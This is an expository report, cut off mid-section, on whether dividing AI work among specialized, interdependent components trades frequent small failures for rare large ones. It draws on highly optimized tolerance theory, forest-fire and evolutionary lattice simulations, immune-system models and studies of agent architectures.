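# Robust-yet-fragile tradeoffs in specialized, interdependent AI systems

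## What is being compared, and the terms needed

Engineers can build one artificial intelligence (AI) system that handles a whole range of tasks alone, or divide the work among narrower components that pass results to one another. Dividing the work tends to make each component better and cheaper at its own job, but it also means the whole system can stop when one component does. The question is whether shifting from self-contained AI systems to specialized, interdependent ones makes everyday failures rarer while concentrating the remaining risk in rare, very large failures. No study settles this directly. The evidence comes from several fields, including optimization theory, laboratory biology, cloud outage records and experiments on AI models, and these fields use different terms.

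A *generalist* is a system that can do a range of tasks alone. A *specialist* is a component that does one narrow function well and relies on others for the rest. *Interdependence* means that one component stops working, or works wrongly, when another fails. A *cascade* is a sequence of failures in which each causes the next. *Tight coupling* is interdependence with so little slack that a fault spreads before anyone can step in. Two programs are loosely coupled if they exchange files overnight and a clerk reads them in the morning, but tightly coupled if they exchange data every millisecond.

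A distribution of losses has a *heavy tail* when very large losses are much more common than a bell curve would suggest. A system is *robust yet fragile* when it withstands the disturbances it was designed for but suffers badly from others. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, Carlson and Doyle presented a theory of the same name (HOT), in which optimizing a system against known risks produces both robust-yet-fragile behaviour and heavy-tailed losses.

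### Three meanings of "specialized"

The word "specialized" can refer to three different properties. Carlson and Doyle apply it to arrangements tuned to the most common disturbances. In everyday speech it means having a narrow function, as a heart surgeon does. Many writers on AI also assume that a specialized system depends on others.

Each property can occur without the other two. A farmhouse behind a levee just high enough for the floods of an ordinary decade is tuned to frequent disturbances, but its household is not specialized and does not rely on neighbours. A chess program is specialized, but it is not tuned to any disturbance and plays just as well when every other program on the machine has crashed. Two general-purpose AI models that each need the other's approval before acting are interdependent, but neither is specialized or tuned to any disturbance.

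This distinction determines which systems a piece of evidence applies to. Highly optimized tolerance (HOT) is about tuning, so it applies as much to a single general model trained against the known kinds of misuse as to a team of narrow models. Outage records are mostly about dependence. The definition of a specialist above requires narrow function and dependence, but not tuning.

### An example with ten units

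A small calculation shows what dependence does to losses, and what shared flaws do. The failure rates are invented; only the arithmetic matters.

Suppose that ten generalists each do a tenth of the work and fail independently, each on 1% of days. A failure removes a tenth of the day's output, so the average loss is 1%. At least one generalist fails on 1 − 0.99^10 = 9.6% of days, or about 35 days a year, but nearly always only one does. At least half the output is lost about once in 40 million days. All of it is lost only if all ten fail on the same day, which has a probability of 0.01^10, or 10^-20.

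Suppose ten specialists replace them, and all ten must work for the system to produce any output. Each is ten times as reliable, failing on 0.1% of days. The chance that at least one fails on a given day is 1 − 0.999^10 = 0.996%, and every such failure stops all output, so the average loss is again about 1%. Bad days fall from about 35 a year to fewer than four, while average output stays about the same. An operator who tracks only those two measures would miss that a bad day now eliminates all of the output instead of a tenth.

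In the final case, the units are still generalists, but all ten are copies of one design, and a shared flaw stops them all on 1% of days even though no unit depends on another. This is a *common-mode failure*, in which several parts fail at the same time because they share a flaw or a supplier.

| Arrangement | Days with any loss | Average loss | Chance of total loss on a given day |
|---|---|---|---|
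| Ten independent generalists | 9.6% | 1% | 10^-20 |
| Ten specialists, all required | 0.996% | 0.996% | 0.996% |
| Ten generalist copies with a shared flaw | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The shared flaw can cause most total losses even if it doesn't cause every failure. If it causes only a tenth of each copy's failures, all the copies still fail together about once in a thousand days, and the remaining failures, which are independent, add almost nothing to that rate.

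The comparison also depends on each specialist being ten times as reliable as a generalist. If each is only twice as reliable, failing on 0.5% of days, the whole system stops on 4.9% of days and its average loss is nearly five times that of the generalists. As the number of required parts grows, each part must be more reliable for the system to match the generalists' average loss.

*Redundancy* means having identical parts that can stand in for one another. If each specialist has an independent spare with the same failure rate, a function is lost only when both fail, one day in a million, and the whole system stops about one day in 100,000. A flaw shared by a part and its spare cancels most of that gain. *Degeneracy*, a term from biology, means having structurally different parts that can do the same job in some conditions and different jobs in others. It offers some protection where identical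 spares would fail together. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, recommends a similar arrangement, with small AI models as the default and a large general one as the fallback. The survey intends the fallback for cases that are too hard for small models, but it could in principle also cover for a broken one.

The ten-unit example has only modest or total losses, but a cascade in a real system can stop at any size in between.

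### How AI is built at the end of 2026

The simplest form is a single general model. A large language model is a program, trained on huge amounts of text, that responds to requests in ordinary language. Engineers measure its size in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Many such models now work as agents, which call other software and act in several steps. *AgentFloor* (2026) describes the common default as sending all of an agent's calls, even simple lookups, to a leading developer's flagship model. An organization that does this has a generalist. A thousand organizations that do this with the same model resemble the ten copies in the example more than the ten independent units.

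Some single models contain specialized parts. In a *mixture of experts*, a routing component activates only part of the network for each fragment of text. Gemma4 26B, for example, has 26 billion parameters but uses roughly 4 billion at a time. Its operator still installs, updates and switches it off as a single system. Researchers test how far a model's parts depend on one another through *ablation*, which means removing or disabling a part to see what the whole model loses.

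In a routed collection, a dispatcher chooses which of the separate models handles each task. Aravind Srinivas, head of the AI search company Perplexity, believes this choosing system is becoming the real product, according to *The AI race is shifting from bigger models to cheaper, smarter systems* (2026), a summary of a CNBC report. In *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026) studied a working example, an open-source home-automation system called Wactorz. It calls models for five tasks: sorting the user's request, classifying the action, turning words into device commands, planning longer automations, and writing the code for those automations.

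Wactorz depends on some of its components more than others. If the model that writes code fails, the lights still respond to a direct command. An automation that uses both the planner and the code writer fails if either one does. The dispatcher, which sorts requests, runs on every one, and when it sorts a request wrongly, the quality of the later components doesn't matter. In a live test, one configuration mistook a request to turn off the living-room lights in two minutes for conversation, and nothing happened. A routed collection is therefore a mixture of the first two rows of the table, because a broken specialist affects only its own share of the work, while a broken dispatcher affects all of it.

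An *agent team* is several AI agents that divide a task and pass work to one another. Anthropic's documentation for its coding tool describes subagents that each have their own instructions, permitted tools and working memory, and return results to the main agent. In *An Outlook on the Opportunities and Challenges of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Tian, Luo and colleagues (2025) represent a team as a network, with an arrow from one agent to another if the second observes the first's output. They contrast teams that vote, and so survive the loss of a few members, with teams in which any single failure makes the whole team fail.

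The "specialists" in such a team are often the same general model given different instructions. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) defines an agent by its base model, instructions and tools, and notes that most current frameworks use the same base model for every agent. In *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026), for instance, agents that compete for the same role run on the same model and differ in their instructions or assigned documents.

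*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* uses a simple argument to show how slight this specialization can be. One copy of the model can play each role in turn, with the same instructions and visible history that the separate agents would have had. The single model then produces the same distribution of transcripts as the team, provided that the tools behave predictably, the hand-offs depend only on the visible record, and any randomness is shared. In experiments on seven benchmarks, which included coding, mathematics and planning tasks, a single agent did about as well as the teams.

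This combination can lead to rare large failures in two ways. An error can pass from agent to agent, as among the ten specialists, and a weakness in the shared model can affect every agent without having to spread. Whether the two risks add up in practice needs to be tested, since different instructions may lead the same model to fail on different inputs.

Much also depends on how much slack a system has. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 development teams and surveyed the builders of 86 deployed systems between April and November 2025. In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 66% could tolerate response times of minutes or longer. By these measures the coupling was loose, but the figures are now a year old and agents now handle much longer tasks.

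### Whether specialists are replacing generalists

The best-known case for specialists comes from Belcak and colleagues (2025), in *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*. They argue that an agent uses only a small part of what a general model can do, because developers write long instructions that confine the model to a few repetitive jobs. A small model, which they define as one that runs on an ordinary consumer device, could learn those jobs directly. It would keep more reliably to the strict output format that the surrounding software expects, and developers could retrain it overnight. Serving a model of 7 billion parameters costs 10 to 30 times less than serving one of 70 to 175 billion. Belcak and colleagues also examined three open-source agents and, as *Exstill* (2026) reports, estimated that small models could handle 40% to 70% of the agents' calls to large models.

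Belcak and colleagues concede that the industry's standard arrangement is a single generalist serving all requests. They attribute this to sunk investment, unsuitable benchmarks and a lack of publicity for small models. They discuss two objections at more length. The first is that a large model will always understand language better than a small one of the same generation, even on a narrow task. They reply that fine-tuning (further training on examples of the task) closes the gap, and that agents break problems into steps too simple for the difference to matter. The second is that a generalist is more economical, because a provider can keep it constantly busy, while a specialist sits idle between requests. They consider this question unresolved.

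Later tests give the argument partial support. Kasnesis and colleagues ran nine models through 280 cases from the home-automation system. The best all-round small model they could run locally was statistically indistinguishable from two commercial models on every kind of call except writing code, which was one of five. The result for device commands is shaky, because the local model and the stronger commercial one had different outcomes in five cases, and the local model failed all five. In live use, a configuration that used the commercial model only for planning and code succeeded in 39 of 43 cases, the same as using it for everything, at 28% of the cost. The local models were small, general-purpose models given narrow tasks without being trained for them.

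Gains can be larger when developers train a model for the task. *Exstill* cites an 8-billion-parameter model that outperformed a 402-billion-parameter one at picking the right tool from a library of more than ten thousand. In robotics, *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) compared one shared model, which had a success rate of 27.2%, with a bank of models trained on subsets of 100 tasks, which reached 40.6%. Only one model from the bank ran in each trial, so the specialists did not depend on one another. The investment firm Bridgewater and the AI company Thinking Machines Lab tuned a model on the judgements of Bridgewater's investors. Thinking Machines Lab's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* reports that the tuned model beat every leading general model they tried. PYMNTS's *An AI Trained on Wall Street's Own Data Just Beat GPT* gives the scores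 as 84.7% against 78.2%, at about a fourteenth of the cost per task.

Such leads may not last. *هل تهدد نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي الأصغر شركات التكنولوجيا الكبرى؟* (Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor, 2026), the Arabic version of a Financial Times column on whether smaller models threaten the big technology companies, describes a legal model tuned by the company Harvey. The model matched the leading general models at one eleventh of the cost, but days before the results came out, Anthropic released a new general model that overtook it. Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor think Bridgewater's advantage may last longer because it rests on knowledge that outside models cannot obtain.

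Training a model for a specialty also does not always make it better at that specialty. In *Mo' Models, Mo' Problems*, Marjanović, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared a general Llama model with two versions that other developers had tuned for physics and chemistry. The general version did better in every science they tested, and its lead was clearest in physics and chemistry. They also combined models into pools, by routing and by voting, and found that enlarging the pool nearly always lowered performance. If specialists are no more reliable than the generalists they replace, they offer no advantage in the ten-unit example, because the bad days become total and are no less frequent.

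Usage data are older and just as divided. *State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic through the model marketplace OpenRouter, found that among open models, small ones were losing share to medium and large ones. It could not count the many small models that firms run on their own machines. Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 17 used proprietary frontier models and 14 did no further training. Five fine-tuned models on examples, and four of those five ran the tuned models alongside general ones. In their survey, 59% of deployed agents used more than one model, but only 22 respondents answered that question. Some teams kept several models only because an upgrade would have broken an agent built around the old one.

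## Theory: how optimizing for expected disturbances produces rare large losses

Carlson and Doyle illustrate highly optimized tolerance (HOT) with an idealized forest. They call it "at best remotely connected with forest management", but it is simple enough that they can calculate how optimization affects the size of losses.

### The forest model

The forest is a square grid, 32 cells on a side in the published examples. Each cell either holds a tree or is empty. One spark lands on the grid. If it hits an empty cell, nothing burns. If it hits a tree, the fire spreads from neighbour to neighbour until it has burned the whole connected cluster of trees. The forester knows how likely the spark is to hit each cell, but not which one it will hit. The yield is the average share of the grid that still holds trees afterwards:

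yield = density of trees − expected loss to fire

Planting more trees raises the density, but it also joins clusters together, which raises the expected loss.

Suppose the forester plants at random. At low densities, the clusters are small and nearly every tree survives. At the *critical density*, a cluster that spans the grid appears, and beyond that point a single spark can burn much of the forest. The yield therefore peaks near the critical density and falls towards zero as the grid fills.

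A forester who chooses where to leave gaps can do much better. Carlson and Doyle tried two methods. One starts with a full grid, clears whole rows and columns, and searches for the best number and position of these cuts. The other starts with an empty grid and adds one tree at a time, always in the cell that gives the highest expected yield. Although the second method examines only a tiny fraction of the possible layouts, it reaches yields above 0.9, at densities far above the critical one. Both methods produce compact patches of trees separated by firebreaks (lines of empty cells). The firebreaks are closer together where sparks are more common, so most fires are small, but a fire that starts where sparks are rare burns a large patch.

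The resulting fire sizes approximately follow a *power law*, a heavy-tailed distribution in which the chance of a loss of at least size *s* is proportional to *s* raised to a fixed negative exponent. Carlson and Doyle used a spark pattern based on a bell curve to show that the heavy tail came from the design and not from the sparks. The pattern does have to be uneven, because if sparks are equally likely everywhere, the best layout has patches of equal size and no fire is much larger than another.

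An older explanation of power laws, *self-organized criticality*, involves no design. Its standard example is a sandpile on a grid. Grains drop onto random cells, and a cell that accumulates four grains topples, passing one to each neighbour, which may then topple too. The pile settles by itself into a state in which the next grain may move nothing or may start an avalanche across the whole grid. *Power laws and Self-Organized Criticality in Theory and Nature* (Marković and Gros, 2013) contrasts the sandpile, where chance amplifies a small fluctuation into a large event, with HOT, where large events come from a design that keeps frequent losses small but allows rare disturbances to do great damage.

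Optimization does not make large fires more common than having no design at all. Carlson and Doyle found that the random grid near its critical density had the largest fires on average, even though it held the fewest trees. It is fairer to compare a design tuned to the expected sparks with one that ignores where sparks fall.

### How large each patch should be

Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002), in *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, derived the best patch sizes exactly, by treating the forest as continuous ground instead of a grid. Let *p* be the density of sparks at a place and *s* the size of the patch around it. Let *a* be the cost of a firebreak per unit of length, *g* a number close to 1 that depends on the patch's shape, and *d* the number of dimensions, which is 2 for a map. Each unit of ground then has two expected costs:

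expected cost = *ps* + *agd* × *s*^(−1/*d*)

The first term is the loss to fire, because a spark burns the whole patch. The second is the cost of firebreaks, which is higher for small patches because they have more boundary for their area. Enlarging a patch slightly adds *p* to the first term for each unit of added size, and saves *ag* × *s*^(−(1+1/*d*)) in the second. The total is lowest where these two amounts are equal, which gives the rule for patch size:

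*s* = (*ag*/*p*)^(*d*/(*d*+1))

In two dimensions the exponent is 2/3, so where sparks are 1,000 times rarer, the best patches are 1,000^(2/3) = 100 times larger. Each of these patches burns a tenth as often, because it is a target 100 times as big for sparks that are 1,000 times rarer, but each fire destroys 100 times as much.

Suppose a forest has two districts of 100 hectares each, and trees grow back between fires. Ten sparks a year land in the busy district and one spark a century lands in the quiet one. If the best patch size in the busy district is one hectare, the rule makes the quiet district a single 100-hectare patch. The busy district then has ten one-hectare fires a year, while the quiet district burns completely once a century. Over the long run the quiet district loses only a tenth as much forest as the busy one, so the forester has no reason to spend more on protecting it.

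With the same total length of firebreak, the forester could instead have divided both districts into equal patches of about 3.3 hectares.

| Design | Average loss per spark | Largest loss | Average loss per spark if sparks become equally common in both districts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the expected sparks | 1.1 ha | 100 ha | 50.5 ha |
| Equal patches | 3.3 ha | 3.3 ha | 3.3 ha |

In this model, tuning cuts the average loss by two thirds but makes the largest loss 30 times worse. Both designs face the same sparks, so tuning makes ordinary losses smaller but no less frequent.

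The patch-size rule also leads to the power law. Fires of size *s* or larger start only where the density of sparks is below a threshold proportional to *s*^(−(1+1/*d*)). If sparks follow a two-dimensional bell curve, the total chance that one lands there is proportional to the threshold. The chance of a fire of at least size *s* therefore has the exponent −(1+1/*d*), or −3/2 on a map, so fires at least 100 times as large are 1,000 times rarer.

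Newman and colleagues checked this in simulations, where the slopes agreed well with the predicted −2 on a line of 10,000 cells and −3/2 on a 128-by-128 grid. Many other spark patterns with thin tails give the same exponent with small corrections. If the spark pattern follows a power law, the exponent depends on the pattern.

### Two ways the design can fail

The forester accepts the large fires described so far, knowing that the quiet district will burn one day. HOT designs are also vulnerable to flaws and surprises, which the forester has not allowed for.

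One is a gap in a firebreak. If a single cell that should be empty holds a tree, fire can pass through it into the next patch. In the two-district example, suppose a gap joins the quiet district to one neighbouring patch in the busy district. That patch catches fire once a decade, and each of its fires now also burns the quiet district. A loss of about 100 hectares, which the forester expected once a century, happens about once every nine years. Carlson and Doyle note that on a random grid, by contrast, small changes do not alter the distribution of fires.

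The other is a change in where sparks fall. Carlson and Doyle took a layout optimized for a bell curve of sparks and spread the sparks evenly over it. The frequency of fires then rose in proportion to their size, because a spark was more likely to land in a larger patch. The last column of the table shows the same effect. The average loss per spark is 46 times higher, although the number of sparks has not changed.

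Carlson and Doyle see this pattern in real systems. The internet keeps working when a router fails but is extremely sensitive to bugs in network software. A power grid's many connections and protective relays help it withstand most disturbances, yet a small fault can still set off a cascade of failures that costs billions of dollars. Alderson and Doyle (2010) argue that complexity in networked infrastructure can itself create new fragility.

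A designer can guard against both dangers by planting fewer trees than the optimum and accepting a lower yield. Carlson and Doyle describe this as common engineering practice. Regular redesign can also help. Marković and Gros explain that a system that keeps adapting can stay close to its optimum if the disturbances change slowly enough.

### From forests to any limited budget

*Power Laws, Highly Optimized Tolerance, and Generalized Source Coding* (Doyle and Carlson, 2000) generalizes the forest example into the *probability-loss-resource model*, which leaves out the forest's spatial layout. Each category of disturbance has a probability *p*, receives an amount *r* of some protective resource, and causes a loss *l* that shrinks as *r* grows. The designer divides a fixed total of the resource among the categories to minimize the average loss.

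The result depends on how quickly protection reduces losses. Doyle and Carlson assume that, apart from a cutoff for small events, the loss is proportional to *r*^(−*β*). With *β* = 2, doubling the resource cuts the loss to a quarter. The division is best when moving a little of the resource from one category to another would not lower the average loss. Each category's share is then proportional to *p*^(1/(1+*β*)). When *β* = 2, a category that is 1,000 times rarer gets a tenth of the resource and has losses about 100 times as large, as in the forest.

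For systems divided by physical barriers, Doyle and Carlson set *β* equal to the number of dimensions. A forest on a map has *β* = 2. A long document that a web designer splits into a chain of linked files has *β* = 1, with file size as the loss and links as the limited resource. The probability of a loss of at least size *l* falls as a power law with exponent −1/*β*, so a smaller *β* gives a thinner tail. In the limiting case of *β* = 0, which corresponds to data compression, there is no power law, so optimizing against known risks does not always produce a heavy tail.

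In this version, the designer's worst errors in judging probabilities concern disturbances they thought were very rare, because those categories received almost no protection. Doyle and Carlson estimate that such an error can lead to a loss about as large as that from the system's largest event. Tuning a system more closely to expected disturbances improves its performance but may increase its losses if those expectations are wrong.

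### Whether the heavy tail is avoidable

*Complexity and robustness* (2002) presents highly structured design and robust-yet-fragile behaviour as "inevitably intertwined". Newman and colleagues showed that the heavy tail, at least, depends on assuming that the designer is *risk-neutral*. The designer in the original model is a forester who considers losing 100 hectares at once exactly as bad as losing one hectare 100 times. Many designers would disagree, especially if one large loss could end the enterprise. Newman and colleagues compare this forester to a gambler who maximizes total return and is certain to be ruined eventually.

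They therefore gave the forester a *utility function*, which measures how good an outcome is when a share *s* of the forest burns:

*u*(*s*) = (1 − *s*)^*α* / *α*

When *α* = 1, the forester is risk-neutral and the result is the original HOT design. Lower values give large losses more than proportional weight. With *α* = −3, for example, losing one more tree matters 16 times as much when half the forest has already burned as when almost none has. Newman and colleagues call the resulting designs COLD, for "constrained optimization with limited deviations".

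COLD designs follow the same power law for small fires, but large fires are much less common. When *α* is negative, the chance of a fire approaches zero as its size approaches that of the whole forest. Mean yield on a 128-by-128 grid fell only slightly, from 0.904 for the risk-neutral design to 0.900 for *α* = −3 and 0.888 for *α* = −5.

The two-district forest shows why avoiding the largest losses can add little to the average loss. Suppose the forester cuts the quiet district into four patches of 25 hectares and makes the busy district's patches slightly larger to keep the total length of firebreak the same. The largest loss falls from 100 hectares to 25, while the average loss per spark rises only from 1.1 hectares to about 1.3. The average rises so little because the quiet district needed only a small share of the firebreak, and doubling that share takes little from the busy district.

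This weakens the argument that efficiency has to bring catastrophic risk. In this model, a designer who cares about the worst case can remove most of the tail and still keep nearly all of the yield. Newman and colleagues warn that the tradeoff could be worse in other models, including Doyle and Carlson's. They also conjecture, but did not test, that COLD designs cope better with gaps in firebreaks and changes in the sparks because their largest patches are smaller. However cautious the designer is, risk aversion protects only against the kinds of disturbance the designer has thought of.

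### What real fires show

Doyle and Carlson compared their model with records of 4,284 fires on United States Fish and Wildlife Service land and 130,000 web file transfers at Boston University. They fixed *β* in advance from the number of dimensions and fitted only the constants that set the scale. The curves matched the data closely. For fires, their model predicted an exponent of −1/2, while the standard forest-fire model from self-organized criticality gives about −0.15, which is much too flat.

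The continuous-forest version fits worse, and Newman and colleagues point out that their exponent of −3/2 is far from the −1/2 measured for real fires. Carlson and Doyle's early simulations gave about −1, which Newman and colleagues suspect came from too few data points.

The exponent determines how much of the total damage comes from the largest events. *Wildfires, complexity, and highly optimized tolerance* (Moritz, Morais and colleagues, 2005) examined about 800 fires over 85 years in Los Padres National Forest in California, where the exponent is close to −1/2. The 15 largest fires, fewer than 2% of the total, burned half of the area. If the exponent had been −3/2 over the same range of sizes, the tail would have been steeper but still heavy, and the largest 2% would have burned only about a quarter of the area, too little to dominate the losses.

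In *Highly Optimized Tolerance and Power Laws in Dense and Sparse Resource Regimes*, Manning, Carlson and Doyle trace the disagreement to the spacing of the barriers. The continuous version assumes that patch size changes smoothly from place to place, which is reasonable only where barriers are close together. Where they are far apart, patch size changes in jumps. The paper examines a line divided by a limited number of barriers, which covers both situations. The power-law exponent was −2 for small events, as the continuous version predicts in one dimension, and −1 for large events, as the probability-loss-resource model predicts.

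The probability-loss-resource model is therefore the more relevant of the two for rare large losses. Its prediction applies only to data that combine many systems or many years, because a single optimized system has only a few very large patches, too few to form a smooth curve. Manning and colleagues also knew of no clear data that fit the continuous version, and they suggest this is because people rarely record small events.

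A good fit still doesn't show that optimization caused the pattern. Doyle and Carlson acknowledge that nobody had deliberately optimized the forests or the websites in their data, and that fires from periods without human intervention have similar exponents. Moritz and colleagues simulated 500 years of fires in the Santa Monica Mountains from weather, terrain, vegetation and the physics of fire spread. Their simulator contained no optimization, yet its fire sizes matched both the Los Padres records and the HOT curve almost perfectly, apart from the two largest fires. They suggest that natural selection may already have organized the vegetation in a HOT-like way, but say their results do not prove it.

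Power laws are also hard to identify. Marković and Gros explain that other heavy-tailed distributions look like a power law over a limited range, and that telling them apart requires very large data sets. Rinaldi and coauthors note that small, medium and large fires often follow different power laws, and that attempts to derive these laws from theory alone have not fully succeeded.

Carlson and Doyle call the power law the least consequential feature of HOT. They propose looking for sensitivity instead. A system is probably HOT if a small rearrangement or a slight change in conditions radically alters its behavior. In one of their examples, water in a straight, smooth pipe can flow without turbulence at more than 100 times the Reynolds number (a measure of how prone a flow is to turbulence) at which flow in a rough, twisting pipe becomes turbulent. But slight roughness or vibration can destroy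 that advantage. Moritz and colleagues found similar sensitivity in the fire simulator when they let a non-native grass take over after fires. The grass spread, and eventually most fires burned nearly the whole landscape.

### What an AI system would need to fit the model

A company that uses AI agents to handle customer accounts might face common failures, such as wrong refunds, and rare ones, such as the deletion of a customer database. Highly optimized tolerance (HOT) would apply if the company knew roughly how often each kind of failure occurred and divided a fixed budget for safeguards to minimize the average loss. The rare failures would then get the least protection and do the most damage when they happened.

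For the theory to apply, the safeguards would also have to limit the *size* of a failure, as firebreaks do. Spending caps, restricted permissions and backups work this way. Training an AI model to avoid a known mistake mostly makes the mistake less frequent, which is like preventing sparks, and the theory doesn't account for that. The theory also gives no value for AI safeguards of *β*, which describes how quickly losses fall as a company spends more on protection. Someone would have to measure *β* before the theory could predict how heavy the tail would be.

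In the probability-loss-resource model, categories of disturbance also differ only in likelihood, and rare events cause large losses only because the designer protects less against them. But the company knows beforehand that a deleted database costs more than a wrong refund, so even if it were risk-neutral, it would spend more on protecting the database than the rarity of deletions alone would justify.

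The forest model's main limitation for this report is that it has no division of labour. Every tree is the same, and none depends on its neighbours to grow. Connections between trees only spread fire, so the forester can cut them by giving up a little land. Specialized AI components, however, are connected because they depend on one another's output. A barrier between a planning agent and the agent that writes code from its plans would block the plans along with any errors. HOT therefore does not show that dividing work among specialists concentrates losses in rare events. Testing that requires models in which parts differ or depend on one another, such as later simulations of competing, evolving lattices and models of failures that spread between networks.

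## Simulations that pit specialists against generalists

In the forest model, one forester designs one grid and knows how likely a spark is at each site. Researchers have since built simulations without a forester, in which many designs compete, adapt or compensate for one another's failures.

### Hares and tortoises

*Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance* (Zhou, Carlson and Doyle, 2002) treats each forest grid as an organism that reproduces. The simulation starts with 1,000 random grids of 16 by 16 cells. In every generation, each grid has two offspring, and on average one cell in one of the two switches between tree and gap. Sparks are most likely to land in the top left corner, and their probability falls exponentially towards the bottom right. The cells on the bottom-right side of the diagonal make up nearly half of the grid but receive only about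 1% of the sparks.

A grid's fitness is its yield, the share of cells that still hold trees after a fire. For half the grids, the "hares", fitness depends on one spark per generation, which hits the same cell in every hare. For the "tortoises", fitness is the average yield over all possible sparks, weighted by probability. Grids with a yield below 0.4 die, so a hare with trees on 90% of its cells dies if one fire burns more than half the grid. The survivors compete for 1,000 places, but the best 50 of each type always keep theirs.

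Both types evolve patches separated by firebreaks. The tortoises keep a firebreak near the bottom right corner, but the hares lose theirs because in most generations no spark lands there and the fullest grid wins. For long periods the hares hold nearly all the places and the tortoises hold only their 50 protected ones. When a spark does land in the bottom right, the hares' yields fall below 0.4 and only 50 hares remain. Both types then double in each generation until the space is full, and the hares push the tortoises back to 50.

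Zhou and colleagues also recorded losses on larger grids over 20,000 generations. The tortoises' fires followed a power law, as in a forest designed for the full range of sparks. The hares' fires had an even heavier tail, with more very large fires than you would expect from their smaller ones. Selecting on recent experience alone therefore produced a heavier tail than optimizing against the true odds. A company that chooses AI components by their failure rates in a one-month trial makes the same kind of selection, because a failure that happens once a decade will almost never occur during the trial.

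The hares nearly die out together because they have become almost identical and the same spark hits all of them. Fire never spreads from one grid to another, so this is a common-mode failure and not a cascade between organisms. If each hare faced its own spark, only a few would die in a typical generation.

The rules also favour the tortoises. As Zhou and colleagues state them, a tortoise's survival depends on its average yield, which no single spark can lower. But they got similar cycles when they replaced the tortoises with slowly mutating grids judged on single sparks, as hares are. Lowering the death threshold made the hares' collapses less frequent. Without protected places, one type took over within about ten generations, mostly by luck. When the hares took over, a rare spark eventually killed them all, whereas the tortoises lasted indefinitely.

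### Generalists that turn into specialists

In another variant, which the 2002 paper describes as unpublished, the grids live in two habitats and can migrate between them. Sparks are equally common everywhere in one habitat and concentrated in a corner in the other. Grids in the even habitat become "generalists", with regularly spaced firebreaks, and almost never suffer large extinctions. Grids in the uneven habitat become "specialists". With no protected places, the specialists eventually die out. In example runs on UC Santa Barbara's *Evolutionary Lattice Model* page, they died out after about 160 generations with fast mutation and 400 with slow mutation.

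Generalists from the even habitat then move into the empty one. They thrive there, lose the firebreaks they rarely need, and become specialists that the next rare spark can wipe out. *Evolutionary dynamics and highly optimized tolerance* (Zhou, Carlson and Doyle, 2005) presents this version and describes the same cycle. Introducing robust designs after a disaster therefore helps only temporarily if the selection pressure stays the same.

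The relapse depends on long periods in which the pattern of sparks does not change. *Evolution in a Changing Environment* (Baronchelli, Chater and colleagues, 2013) likewise found that specialists can dominate when some feature of the environment is stable enough. In a simulation of evolving antibodies, *Tuning environmental timescales to evolve and maintain generalists* (2019) found that changing the targets at an intermediate pace could preserve generalists. Specialists had time to evolve into generalists, but generalists did not have time to specialize again. With fixed targets, generalists tended to disappear even when they were about as fit as specialists, because there were far more ways to be a specialist.

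None of these specialists relies on another organism for part of its work, so the lattice results are evidence about tuning, not dependence.

### An immune system that learns too much

Overspecialization can also develop within a single system. *Robustness and Fragility in Immunosenescence* (Stromberg and Carlson, 2006) models how immune defences weaken with age. The simulated body has *naive* cells, whose random receptors together give some protection against almost any infection, and *memory* cells, which respond quickly to infections the body has already had. The total number of cells between infections is fixed at 33,000, so each new memory cell replaces a naive one.

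Stromberg and Carlson's simulation has 36 possible infections, a few common and most rare. They measure the loss from an infection by adding up the amount of the invading microbe over the course of the infection. In one illustration, the first exposure caused a loss of 8,860, and the second, with memory cells ready, caused a loss of 1,525.

The simulated immune system then faced 400 infections drawn at random. The expected loss from the next infection fell until about the 250th, as memory of the common infections built up. After that it rose, because few naive cells were left to fight infections the body had not met. The potential loss from rare infections grew even while the expected loss was falling. Across 600 runs, losses varied little at the start, varied more at infection 250, and had an extremely heavy tail by infection 400.

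Unlike a risk-neutral forester, who would stop at the point of lowest expected loss and accept the heavy tail there, the immune system keeps making memory cells after they have ceased to help on average. From then on, both the average loss and the tail get worse. This happens only if some infections are so rare that the body first meets them after it has run short of naive cells. The model uses a fixed set of infections with fixed probabilities, but Stromberg and Carlson expect newly arising diseases to expose the same weakness.

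The result also depends on the assumptions that the number of cells is fixed and that memory of one infection gives no protection against another. Real immune systems are less rigid. *Past Life and Future Effects*, a review of immunity to influenza, cites experiments in which mice's supply of CD8 T cells, a type of immune cell, grew with experience. *Latent CMV makes older adults less naïve* (Pawelec, 2022) reports that older adults have fewer naive CD8 T cells. But *Age and Latent Cytomegalovirus Infection Do Not Affect the Magnitude* reports that age did not affect the size of these cells' first response to the virus that causes COVID-19. The depletion is well supported, but the harm that the model predicts from it is less certain.

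The closest AI counterpart is a single fixed-size model that its developer keeps retraining on the most common requests. A collection of separate models avoids the constraint if its operator can add a specialist while keeping the general model that handles unfamiliar cases.

### Parts that can cover for one another

Dividing work among parts with limited roles can also make a system more robust if the roles overlap. Suppose four workers share four tasks, A to D, and each worker can do two of them. In one arrangement, two workers can do A and B, and the other two can do C and D. In the other, the skills form a ring, where one worker can do A and B, the next B and C, the next C and D, and the last D and A. Two workers can do each task in both arrangements, so the total capabilities are the same.

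Each task normally needs one worker, but one day A needs none and C needs two. The paired arrangement fails because one of the A-and-B workers is idle and cannot do C. In the ring, the A-and-B worker takes over B, which frees the B-and-C worker to help with C. This shifts the spare capacity from A to C, although no worker can do both A and C.

There are 19 ways to divide four units of work among the tasks if no task needs more than two. The ring can handle 15 of them and the pairs only nine. The pairs do better in two cases, such as when A and D each need two workers and the others need none.

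*Networked buffering* (Whitacre and Bender, 2010) proposes that such chains of reassignment make many natural and human systems robust. Whitacre and Bender tested the idea on simulated cells whose proteins must meet demands for several functions. In the redundant version, the cells have groups of identical proteins. In the degenerate version, any two proteins share at most one function. *Degeneracy* (Whitacre and Bender, 2009) describes the basic experiment, which had 16 proteins, eight functions, two functions per protein and 50 runs for each version.

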